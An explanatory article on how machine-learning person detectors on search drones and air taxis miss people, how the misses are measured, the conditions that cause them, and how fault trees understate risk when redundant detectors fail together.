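# Missed detections by machine-learning person classifiers in safety-critical aerial systems

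## What does a person detector do on an aircraft, and what happens when it misses someone?

A person detector is software that locates people in images. Drones and experimental air taxis use it to find people who need help and to keep the aircraft or its load away from people below. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, programs that learn to recognise people from large sets of images in which humans have marked them. Engineers don't write the rules the program uses to tell a person from a tree stump, so its errors are hard to explain.

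A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the detector fails to report a person who is in the image. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it reports a person where there is none. Every detector makes both errors, and engineers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on what the aircraft is used for.

### Search, landing and delivery

A search drone takes more photographs than a few people can look through, so rescue teams use a detector to pick out the places worth checking. The first rescue that the scientific literature credits to this method took place in south-east Poland in June 2021. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease had left home the previous afternoon and not come back. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the detection software, describe the search in *First Successful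 Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*. Mountain rescuers ran 782 drone photographs from four flights through the software, which marked 81 hits. One flight accounted for 32 of the hits, including the man, and an analyst went through those 32 in 2 minutes and 15 seconds.

False alarms did little harm that day, but a miss would have been serious. The same authors cite a study from Virginia in which 46% of Alzheimer's patients who had been lost for more than 24 hours were dead when searchers reached them, and this man had been lost for longer than that. If the software had failed to mark him, nothing on the analyst's screen would have revealed the error. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), an audit of search-and-rescue detectors, explains that an operator who looks at a frame without detections cannot tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has failed,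 so the team moves on to the next sector. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same harm in forest searches, where a lost detection can move the right location down the list of places to visit.

False alarms can hamper a search by using up the operator's attention and, as Kim and colleagues point out, by sending responders out for nothing. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added simulated sun glare on water to one set of test images, one detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

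A person detector can also check whether a landing site is clear. Air taxis are small, mostly electric aircraft that take off and land vertically and carry passengers on demand. Pak, Asmer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Urban Air Mobility Become Reality?*, expect their landing sites, called vertiports, to be on the ground and on the roofs of car parks and train stations, close to many people. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi over two vertiport pads at a German airfield, with mannequins in place of people. In their concept, a detector checks the pad through the onboard camera during the approach, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. If the detector misses someone, the automatic landing continues with a person below, which is immediately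 unsafe. After a false alarm, the aircraft can hover and look again, fly to another site, or hand the decision to a pilot.

Torens and colleagues warn that a false alarm becomes dangerous too once an aircraft has no other place to land, and that an attacker who could cause false alarms at many sites at once could keep aircraft from landing at all. In the extreme case, an emergency landing, a drone with a failing motor or an almost empty battery has to come down within minutes, and a false alarm over a clear field may send it to a worse site.

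Delivery drones face a smaller version of the landing problem. *See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) describes a system that checks the pad where a drone is about to leave a package, marks it as unsafe if something is on it, and ranks other spots nearby. A false alarm causes a detour or a failed delivery, while a miss can bring the package or the drone down on someone. *See&Say* also counts a pad as unsafe when people are standing around it, even if nobody is on it. A system that checks only whether people overlap the pad would approve that drop even if it detected everyone, so accurate detection alone does not ensure a safe decision.

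An aircraft that is landing or making a delivery can abort, an option a search team does not have. This is a good reason to accept many false alarms in exchange for few misses. But the option does not protect a person the detector misses, because the aircraft then has no reason to abort. It continues its approach, just as a search continues when the detector reports no one.

### From pixels to reported boxes

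HERIDAL is a public collection of aerial wilderness photographs, each 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. A computer stores each photograph as 12 million pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A person might fill a square 60 pixels on a side, about one part in 3,300 of the picture. Neural networks usually take smaller images, and shrinking the photograph to a width of 1,024 pixels would leave the person 15 pixels across. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore cut each photograph into 20 overlapping tiles of 1,024 pixels and ran the detector on every tile. The tiles overlap so that a person cut off by the edge of one appears whole in another.

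The network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, one part of the network then proposes rectangular regions that might contain an object, and another part, the classifier stage, scores how strongly each region resembles a person. Single-stage detectors score a dense set of candidate boxes in one pass. Many drones carry single-stage detectors from the YOLO family because they are fast. Engineers often call the whole component a "person classifier", although classification is only one step in it.

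The score is a number between 0 and 1, but it can't be read as a probability. The detector reports only those boxes whose score reaches the confidence threshold. On HERIDAL, Vinaykumar and Kamasani settled on a threshold of 0.99 for Faster R-CNN and 0.45 for a recent YOLO model. At those thresholds, the YOLO model would report a box scoring 0.6 as a person, while Faster R-CNN would discard it.

The detector usually draws several boxes around the same person, especially where tiles overlap. The last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily and deletes the rest. It can also delete the box of a real person who is sitting close beside another. The output therefore lacks a box for a person whether they covered too few pixels, no region covered them, their score was too low, or non-maximum suppression removed their box.

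Some newer detectors, called open-vocabulary detectors, look for whatever the operator types in, so their results also vary with the request. A search team can ask for a person, or for a person together with clothes, shoes and a bag. Searching for belongings can help find a person. In July 2025, software that flagged suspicious spots in drone photographs led Italian rescuers to the helmet, and so to the body, of a hiker missing for almost a year, according to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*. But in three of the four detectors that Kim and colleagues tested, adding belongings to the request also changed the results for people on the same images. A detector of this kind may put a box in the right place but label it "clothes", which is a miss if only detected people are counted.

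### Counting hits and misses

To count errors, testers need images on which humans have drawn a box around every person, and a rule for deciding when a reported box matches a drawn one. The usual rule rests on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Two identical boxes score 1, and two boxes that don't overlap score 0. Testers commonly count a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, as do Torens and colleagues, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani. Each drawn box can match only one reported box. An unmatched drawn box is a missed detection, and an unmatched reported box is a false alarm.

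Suppose a person lying on the ground fills a box 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 80 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6 and counts as a hit. If the shift is 14 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.48, and the tester must record a miss and a false alarm. Niedzielski and colleagues recommend an image scale of no more than 2 centimetres of ground per pixel for searches, so 14 pixels is at most 28 centimetres, and a rescuer would still find the person. Some of the misses in published results are harmless in this way. The rule also leaves out some real misses, because a person completely hidden under a tree crown isn't in the image and so isn't counted, even though the searchers have missed them.

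Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds. The miss rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to one. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. If a detector finds 17 of the 20 people in a set of images and raises 5 false alarms, its recall is 17/20, or 85%, its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%, and its precision is 17/22, or about 77%.

Moving the threshold changes all three. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows show what the same detector might do at a lower and a higher threshold. All the numbers are invented.

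| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 85% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 92% |

A rescue team whose analyst can clear a false alarm in four seconds would readily choose the top row. Researchers often choose differently. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each threshold to maximize the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall that weights them equally. In the table, this method selects the middle row, which has an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.66 and 0.73 for the others, however serious the consequences of missing a person. A published miss rate therefore applies to one threshold, which researchers may have chosen for reasons unrelated to how a particular team will use the detector.

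Precision is also a poor measure for searches because it depends on how many people there are to find. Over a day of empty forest, every report is false and precision is zero, however good the detector. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, avoid this problem by fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms and then reporting the detector's recall at that rate. They also found that when they set the threshold at one location and flew elsewhere, a standard detector produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had allowed.

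### Fault trees and two kinds of failure

Aviation engineers have long used fault trees to work out how a harmful event could happen. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and branches down to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. The events are joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen for the event above to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Each branch ends in a basic event, which the engineer assigns a probability and does not analyse further.

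In a fault tree for an automatic landing, the top event could be that the aircraft comes down on a person. This happens only if a person is on the pad and no warning reaches the autopilot, so an AND gate joins these two events. An OR gate joins the two possible causes of the missing warning: the camera has frozen and keeps sending an old picture, or the detector misses the person throughout the approach. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two: a person on the pad with a frozen camera, and a person on the pad with a missed detection.

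If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities. If someone is on the pad in one landing out of 1,000, the camera freezes in one out of 100,000, and the detector misses one person in ten, then the frozen camera contributes one accident in 100 million landings and the missed detection contributes one in 10,000. Almost all of the risk comes from missed detections, which the tree represents as a single event without showing what causes them.

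The camera and the detector also fail in different ways. A camera fails because a connector works loose or a chip wears out, which engineers call random failure. A manufacturer can estimate the failure rate by running a thousand cameras for a year and counting the breakdowns. Fitting a second camera helps because two seldom break at the same time.

A detector's misses are systematic failures, not the result of wear. They come from its design, which for a neural network includes the images it learned from, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut the light in their test images to about 4.5% of the original, roughly a dim dusk, and three detectors of different designs found nobody. They retrained one of the three twice from different random starting points, and both new versions also found nobody. A backup copy of the same software would not have helped.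 A miss rate such as "one person in ten" is meaningful only alongside the conditions in which it was measured, because the same drone with the same software has different miss rates at noon and at dusk.

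## How often do aerial detectors miss people, and in what conditions?

Current detectors miss between a tenth and a quarter of the people in the clear daylight photographs that researchers usually test them on. They can miss more than half in places that the training images didn't include, and nearly everyone when the light is dim or people are under trees.

Most of the recent figures come from two studies from November 2026. Vinaykumar and Kamasani digitally altered existing photographs to imitate disasters, so most of their results describe simulated conditions. Venkat and Anjali used unaltered photographs and their own drone flights. Nearly all of the evidence concerns search drones, which fly higher than an aircraft about to land and look for people who may be lying half hidden, so the figures don't apply directly to landing or delivery.

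### Clear daylight and unfamiliar places

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on photographs from HERIDAL and on drone video frames from SARD, in which actors play injured or lost people. The detectors missed 21% to 26% of the people in unaltered HERIDAL photographs and 11% or 12% in SARD frames, where the drone flew lower.

Venkat and Anjali got a much worse result from HERIDAL than Vinaykumar and Kamasani did. They divided its 15 locations into three groups and tested a small YOLO model on each group after training it on the other two. With the threshold set at a separate location to allow one false alarm for every two photographs, the model found 45% of the people. Unfamiliar terrain is only one possible reason for the gap between the two studies. Venkat and Anjali also used a smaller network and removed photographs that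 appeared in both the training and the test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used full-size photographs, while Venkat and Anjali shrank each one to 800 pixels across, which reduces a person 60 pixels wide to 12.

At these new locations the model also produced 0.87 false alarms per photograph, above its limit of 0.5. A search team that could not check that many would have to raise the detection threshold, and would then miss more people.

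A second network on the ground recovered some of the misses. The drone sends the 16 most promising crops of each image, about 154 kilobytes, to a computer that scores them again. Venkat and Anjali found that this raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points, and about half of the gain came from a single location where many of the people were. They could not tell whether false alarms had really fallen. One of the 16 crops was in the right place for 71% of the people, so the ground computer could not find the other 29%. The drone's model produced a box in the right place for 81% of the people, but the drone did not send every box.

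A 2023 search in Japan showed that a detector can do well in tests but poorly in the field. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in southern Nara on 10 April. The authorities decided against using drones because of the dense trees and ended their search after three days, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023). Her family brought in private teams, whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video.

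*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes running a person detector over 18,759 frames from the search for Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL dataset and, by one scoring rule, matched the best published results. In the search, its final version drew boxes in 1,377 frames, many of them around bushes, rocks and branches. The researchers checked the detector's output by hand and passed four frames to the search team. Wu-Murad was still missing when they published their account.

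Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad was in any of the frames, so it is impossible to calculate a miss rate for her. But the detector routinely missed members of the search team who were in some of the frames. This is direct evidence of misses in a real search, although Manzini and Murphy do not report how many there were.

### Light, smoke, dust and rain

Photographs of the same disaster scene with and without smoke are rare, so it is hard to measure what smoke alone does to a detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this problem by simulating nine conditions that accompany floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes, each at three strengths. Including the unaltered photographs, they tested three detectors on two collections under 28 conditions, for a total of 168 combinations. They chose each detector's threshold on unaltered photographs and kept it fixed, as a team in the field would have to.

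The table gives the recall of the three detectors at the strongest setting, from the worst of them to the best.

| Simulated condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing water over part of the scene | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Haze lit by fire | 9–40% | 10–41% |
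| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Camera shake | 0% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Rain appears to have little effect in the SARD column and a severe one in the HERIDAL column, largely because of how it was simulated. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the streaks and blur to the size of the image, so simulated camera shake smears a HERIDAL photograph over 100 pixels and a SARD frame over 16. Most people in both collections are between 32 and 96 pixels in size, so the blur in HERIDAL is longer than most of the people. The difference between the columns therefore shouldn't be read as an effect of altitude.

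Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the photographs by almost the same amount, but dust caused more misses in every comparison, so an engineer can't predict the miss rate from the loss of contrast alone. The table also doesn't cover combined conditions, such as those in a flood at night, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied one condition at a time.

Low light reduced detection the most. Photographers measure light in stops, and each stop lost halves the light. At a loss of 4.5 stops, the dim dusk of the earlier example, none of the three detectors found any of the 1,434 people in the two collections. At a loss of 1.6 stops, which leaves a third of the light, YOLOv11 found only 5% of the people in HERIDAL and RT-DETR found none. Faster R-CNN still found 45%, so the images held enough information to find many of the people the other two missed. At 4.5 stops, some of that information may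 have been lost. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated a score that covers all possible thresholds, and it fell almost to zero too, so lowering the threshold would not have found the missing people.

The simulation probably differs from a real dusk in an important way, because real cameras usually respond to failing light with a longer exposure or by amplifying the signal, which produces a brighter picture with more blur or noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not determine whether the darkness or the simulated noise causes the detectors to fail.

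They also ran the YOLO model they had trained on SARD on real night images, the 300 darkest from one part of VisDrone, a large public collection of drone images. It found 2 of 759 people. However, these images showed city streets under artificial light, which look nothing like the staged rescues in SARD, and the researchers didn't test the model on similar daytime images for comparison. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, trained a small YOLO model on VisDrone itself and report that it detected pedestrians in a dimly lit shopping district. They give no count for that scene, and their model found only 41% of people over the whole collection. Still, their result suggests that unfamiliar scenes, as well as darkness, contributed to the 757 misses.

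Retraining on darker images helped a little. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained each detector with extra copies of its training images, darkened to the two milder levels, and tested it at the strongest level. Recall on SARD rose from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR. Part of the original failure therefore came from a lack of dark images in training. In the other 24 simulated conditions, Faster R-CNN's recall rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while YOLOv11's fell by 1.9 and RT-DETR's by 4.3. RT-DETR also lost 3 points on the original photographs. On the real night images, the retrained YOLO model found 4 people instead of 2.

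Detectors also miss people in images from thermal cameras, which are well suited to night searches because they record heat and don't need daylight. A YOLO model that Venkat and Anjali trained for night searches found 54.5% of the people in a public collection of thermal drone images, with about one false alarm for every seven images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani call the loss of detections silent, meaning that it gives no warning. To test this, they compared the two boxes for every person whom a detector found in both the original and the altered photograph. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average overlap between the boxes (IoU) was at least 0.78 in every condition that left anyone to compare, even when the model had lost almost everyone. The remaining boxes stay in place as others disappear, so an operator doesn't see boxes drifting off people, which would have shown that something was wrong. Sun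 glare is an exception because it also produces many false alarms, which an operator can see.

### Height and viewing angle

Altitude matters mainly because it makes people smaller in the image. Engineers express this as the width of ground that one pixel covers, which depends on the camera as well as the altitude. At 6 centimetres per pixel, shoulders half a metre wide span about 8 pixels.

Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, measured how recall changed with image resolution in flights over a Croatian mountain. In July 2024 they photographed 28 people there and used the photographs to train and check a YOLO model. Recall was at least 95% when each pixel covered 2.5 centimetres of ground or less. It fell to 78% at 3.5 to 4 centimetres, 62% at 5.5 to 6, and 14% just above 6.

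In October, Dumenčić and colleagues returned with 78 volunteers, who searched for markers hidden across the mountainside in cloud and fog. The same model did much worse at the same pixel sizes. At 1.5 to 2 centimetres per pixel, it found 71% of the people in one mission and 51% in another, compared with 96% in July. At 3 to 3.5 centimetres, it found 37%, compared with 88%. The researchers attributed the drop to more varied surroundings and a change of cameras. The July test photographs were also taken on the same day as the training images, so the July figures overstate the model's performance. A team that chose its flying height from those figures would have missed far more people than it expected.

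Flying lower doesn't always reduce missed detections. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person walking along a trail from four heights and counted how often the walker was among a detector's 16 highest-scoring results. A YOLO model trained on HERIDAL, given each frame in 24 tiles, included the walker in 92% of frames from 117 metres but only 4% from 9 metres. The likely reason is that a person seen from 9 metres is far larger in a tile than the people in the training photographs. When Venkat and Anjali instead shrank each whole frame to 640 pixels across, the same model's rate fell to 2% at 117 metres and rose to 69% at 9 metres. A YOLO model trained on everyday photographs did best close to the ground, with 88.5% at 9 metres, but never exceeded 18% at 60 metres or above.

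These figures come from one walker and, at 9 metres, only 52 frames, but they still raise a problem for landing. An aircraft landing from 117 metres passes through all of these heights, and none of the settings that Venkat and Anjali tried worked well at both the highest and the lowest.

There is less evidence on viewing angle. A camera pointing straight down records mostly the head and shoulders of a standing person. Sarmah and colleagues, who flew over a university campus at 15 to 30 metres, report that their detector became less reliable in such views and at the edges of the picture. They give no miss rates, and they changed the height and the scene along with the angle, so their flights don't show how much the angle matters by itself. Tilting the camera doesn't fully solve the problem, because people on the far side of the picture are then further away and appear smaller.

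### Clothing, background and posture

People in test datasets are often easier to see than the people searchers need to find. Manzini and Murphy point out that people in the HERIDAL, SARD and WiSARD datasets often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open or on a trail, and hold a drone controller. Lost people tend to seek shelter, and many are covered in mud when rescuers reach them.

Venkat and Anjali filmed a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes. They counted a frame as a success if the person was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring results, which is more lenient than requiring a score above a threshold. From 60 metres and higher, the best YOLO setting succeeded in 0 to 7.5% of frames. When the same person wore a bright vest, the best success rates rose to 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres. At 117 metres the vest helped much less, and no detector succeeded in more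 than one frame in three.

The results with the vest suggest that colour contrast matters a great deal, but the clips don't isolate its effect. When dressed in earth-coloured clothes, the person lay in the open at 117 metres, sat by a tree at 90 metres and was half under the branches at 60 metres, so height, posture and cover all changed together. Some groups contain as few as five frames. Colour may also explain why the walker, who wore red on bright gravel, was much easier to detect. The YOLO model processes each frame separately, so movement itself could not have helped it detect the walker.

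Sarmah and colleagues also noticed that the background affected detection on their campus. Their detector readily found people in dark clothes on concrete, but missed some in low-contrast clothes on grass and some near banners and tables of similar shapes and colours. They judged this by watching the video and did not count the misses.

None of these trials isolated the effect of posture, which must also depend on the viewing angle. Someone lying on the ground covers more pixels than someone standing when the camera is directly overhead, but often fewer when it looks from the side. A figure for people lying down would therefore need to specify the viewing angle.

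### Under trees

Branches can hide a person completely or leave only a few scattered pixels visible. Venkat and Anjali consider *An Autonomous Drone for Search and Rescue in Forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) the strongest of the studies they compare for finding people under forest canopy. In 17 field experiments over conifer, broadleaf and mixed forest, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people. It missed about 10%, a lower rate than the three modern detectors had on HERIDAL in clear daylight.

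The drone achieved this result by combining images. It flies in a straight line for 30 metres, about 35 metres above the ground, and takes a thermal picture every metre. Software aligns the 30 pictures so that each point on the ground is in the same place in all of them, then averages them. Branches are nearer to the camera, so they shift from one aligned picture to the next and blur, while a warm body on the ground stays in place and becomes visible. The detector then examines the averaged picture. In Schedl and colleagues' tests on earlier recordings, average precision was 93% for 30 combined pictures and 62% for single ones. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100% that reflects both misses and false alarms at all thresholds.

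On fixed routes, the drone missed 4 of 34 people and raised one false alarm. In a further series, it could change course, and it flew over a spot again at right angles to its first pass whenever the detector gave that spot a score of at least 5%. It found all eight people in that series. Eight is too few to establish a miss rate, but a second pass from another direction is a sensible remedy because a branch that blocks one line of sight may not block another.

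The method is slow. An earlier version needed 10 minutes to scan a 30-by-30-metre square of forest, according to *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020). The 2021 drone needed a tenth as many pictures for the same area, but Venkat and Anjali note that it still flew at about 1 metre per second and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The method also requires people to be still and warmer than the ground around them, so it would work less well on a hot day and could not be expected to find someone who had died some time before.

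Drones can also fly beneath the branches, as some teams' drones did in the search for Wu-Murad. *ForestPersons* contains 96,482 images, taken at ground level or from low altitude, for training detectors to work there.

In April 2025, a research aircraft photographed 25 square kilometres around the German village of Weitefeld from about 300 metres, as part of a police search for a murder suspect whom the police by then believed dead. The area was about 400 times what the Austrian drone had covered in its eight flights. Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026) report in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* that they thought automatic recognition unrealistic in such dense vegetation, so 160 volunteers went through photographs of the most important zone instead. The volunteers marked 405 finds. Police officers visited the 238 that seemed relevant but did not find the suspect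 at any of them.

Afterwards Nathan and colleagues used the finds to train and test a recent YOLO model. Its confidence scores averaged 0.016% and never rose above 2.6%, so it would have reported nothing at any of the thresholds in the studies above. They also tried programs that detect unusual colours instead of people. Those that rely on colour statistics could flag part of nearly every find, but more than 99% of the pixels they flagged were wrong. Those based on neural networks flagged fewer than 30% of the finds, though the researchers had not trained them on forest images. The finds included barrels, tarpaulins and huts as well as people, so none of these figures is a miss rate for people, but they do show that single colour photographs of dense forest contain little information a detector can use.

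The suspect's body was found that August in an open field, about 200 metres beyond the end of the flight plan. He had hidden and died in a nearby underground concrete pipe, and heavy rain later washed his body out. On the day of the flight he was probably still inside the pipe, where no overhead camera could have recorded him.

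## How does a missed detection fit into a fault tree?

A fault tree gives a missed detection a single probability, although the miss rate varies widely with light and terrain. The tree can still show how much a miss matters and what else has to go wrong before someone is hurt. But the calculated probability of injury can be far too low if the conditions that make the detector miss a person also make its backup fail.

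### A tree for one landing

Suppose that an aircraft checks its landing area in two ways. The main check is a person detector with a camera under the aircraft. The backup is a second person detector from another company, with its own camera and computer. Either can stop the landing. The tree for the top event "the aircraft lands on a person" looks like this, with invented probabilities:

- **The aircraft lands on a person** (AND gate)
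  - A person is in the landing area: 0.01
  - The main check gives no warning (OR gate)
    - The camera fails: 0.00001
    - The detector misses the person although the hardware works: 0.01
  - The backup check gives no warning: 0.1

The first number is the probability per landing, and the others are probabilities given that someone is there. A miss here means that the detector never reports the person during the approach. If it overlooks them in a few images but reports them in time, the aircraft still aborts the landing.

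The presence of a person belongs in the tree, even though it isn't a component failure, because the checks matter only when someone is below. Fencing off the landing area lowers the probability that someone is there, and so lowers the risk, without changing the detector.

The engineer calculates from the bottom up. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a presentation by a company that works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, gives the usual formulas for independent events A and B:

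AND: P = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR gate gives 0.01001 for the main check. The AND gate then gives 0.01 × 0.01001 × 0.1, or about 0.00001 per landing, which is 10 accidents per million landings. Nearly all of them involve a missed detection, so halving the miss rate would halve the risk. The camera contributes one accident per 100 million landings, so a better camera of the same type would make no noticeable difference.

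The same calculation can start from an acceptable accident rate and give the highest miss rate allowed for the main detector. If the operator accepts at most one accident per million landings and nothing else changes, the detector can miss at most one person in 1,000. Without the backup, the limit would be one in 10,000. Two moderately good checks can therefore replace one excellent check, which is hard to build and even harder to test.

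*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. It uses a simplified example to show how much testing this can save. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After a small upward correction for the limited number of tests, their miss probabilities are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

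This saving depends on the sensors' misses being independent. Suppose the second sensor's only miss and one of the third sensor's misses had involved the same pedestrian. The car would then have failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the same correction would give a failure probability of 0.002. That is about 180 times the earlier figure, although each sensor's test record is unchanged.

### When darkness defeats both checks

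The landing tree has the same weakness. The table covers 10,000 landings with a person in the landing area, again with invented numbers. In the first row, the two detectors miss people independently. In the other rows, 78 of the landings take place in the dark, where neither detector finds anyone.

| | Landings | Main detector misses | Backup misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
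| Shared cause: dark | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Shared cause: daylight | 9,922 | 22 | 922 | 2 |
| Shared cause: total | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 80 |

The backup now fails in 80% of the main detector's 100 misses, instead of 10%. The risk becomes 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.00008 per landing, or 80 accidents per million landings, eight times the earlier result. Each detector's overall miss rate is unchanged, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Fewer than 1% of the landings account for almost all of the risk.

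The AND gate is still correct, because both checks have to fail. The mistake is multiplying by the backup's overall failure rate, 0.1, instead of its failure rate in cases where the main detector has missed someone.

The engineer can correct the tree by adding darkness as an event beneath both checks. Darkness and a person in the landing area then form a minimal cut set by themselves, because the backup gives no protection in the dark. Landing only in daylight would reduce the risk to about 2 accidents per million landings. A more accurate backup would reduce it much less, unless that backup worked in the dark.

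*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, treats any set of failures as a "single failure" if engineers cannot show that they are independent. Designers must assume that single failures will happen, however improbable, and ensure that none is catastrophic. By that standard, if two detectors might both fail in the dark, their combined failure counts as a single failure.

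Real detectors miss the same people, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors did in simulated dusk. A detector with a different design can still help in milder darkness, where one of the three kept finding many of the people the others missed.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained networks with different designs, training images and starting points, then measured how much their errors overlapped on small pictures of objects and handwritten characters. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks always fail together. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of images, a correlation of 0.60 means both are wrong on about 0.6% of images, 60 times as many as if their errors were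 independent. In the darkness example, a correlation of only 0.23 is enough to raise the risk eightfold.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional shape, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but did not make their errors independent. The tests show that separate training does not guarantee independent errors, but they were small and didn't involve aerial images, so 0.60 is not an estimate for two landing detectors.

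*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, suggests running several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training data, and treating disagreement as a sign that one may be wrong. This check fails when all of them miss the same person, because there is no disagreement to trigger an alarm.

Sensors of different kinds usually share fewer causes of failure than sensors of the same kind. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight blinding a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and a misaligned sensor can report everything in the wrong place while appearing to work normally. Werling and colleagues add that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser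 light, can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background. In the landing example, a thermal camera would remove darkness as a shared cause, but a tree crown could still hide a person from both cameras.

A miss and the conditions that make it dangerous can also share a cause. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, as Werling and colleagues point out, so the car tends to detect obstacles late when it needs more room to stop. The landing tree would contain a similar link if people were more likely to wander onto an unstaffed pad at night.

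### Finding and modelling shared causes

Engineers can split the data by condition only if they know which conditions matter. Werling and colleagues demonstrate a common mistake, changing one condition at a time, with simulated measurements of how far away a sensor detects another vehicle. They varied four conditions, including the car's speed and the other vehicle's angle. The first 100 runs showed no clear effect of the angle because it mattered only at high speed and they had varied it only at low speed. Another 96 runs covered all 16 combinations and revealed the effect. Tests that apply darkness, rain and camera shake separately could miss a harmful combination in the same way. Werling and colleagues also advise engineers to keep a condition with a weak effect in the model if it affects several sensors.

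They use a Bayesian network to model such conditions. This is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects, and each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it. In the landing example, arrows would lead from the light level to both detectors:

P(both miss) = P(dark) × P(main misses in the dark) × P(backup misses in the dark) + P(daylight) × P(main misses in daylight) × P(backup misses in daylight)

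A fault tree can represent the same calculation as long as every event either happens or doesn't. But light fades gradually, and a detector that works at sunset may fail half an hour later. A Bayesian network can include the light level as a continuous quantity, which is one reason Werling and colleagues prefer it for detailed work.

If engineers suspect a shared cause but can't identify it, they can use a beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of failures affects both components at once. Werling and colleagues warn that this fraction is hard to estimate because good components rarely fail. An engineer who guesses 10% when the true figure is 80% will still greatly underestimate how often both components fail together.

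### Probabilities for hardware, rigour for software

Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, and Boeing developed them into a tool for calculation, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). In a classical fault tree, the basic events are component failures, whose rates engineers can measure. The FAA began attaching numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft came to depend on more complex systems, but it intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

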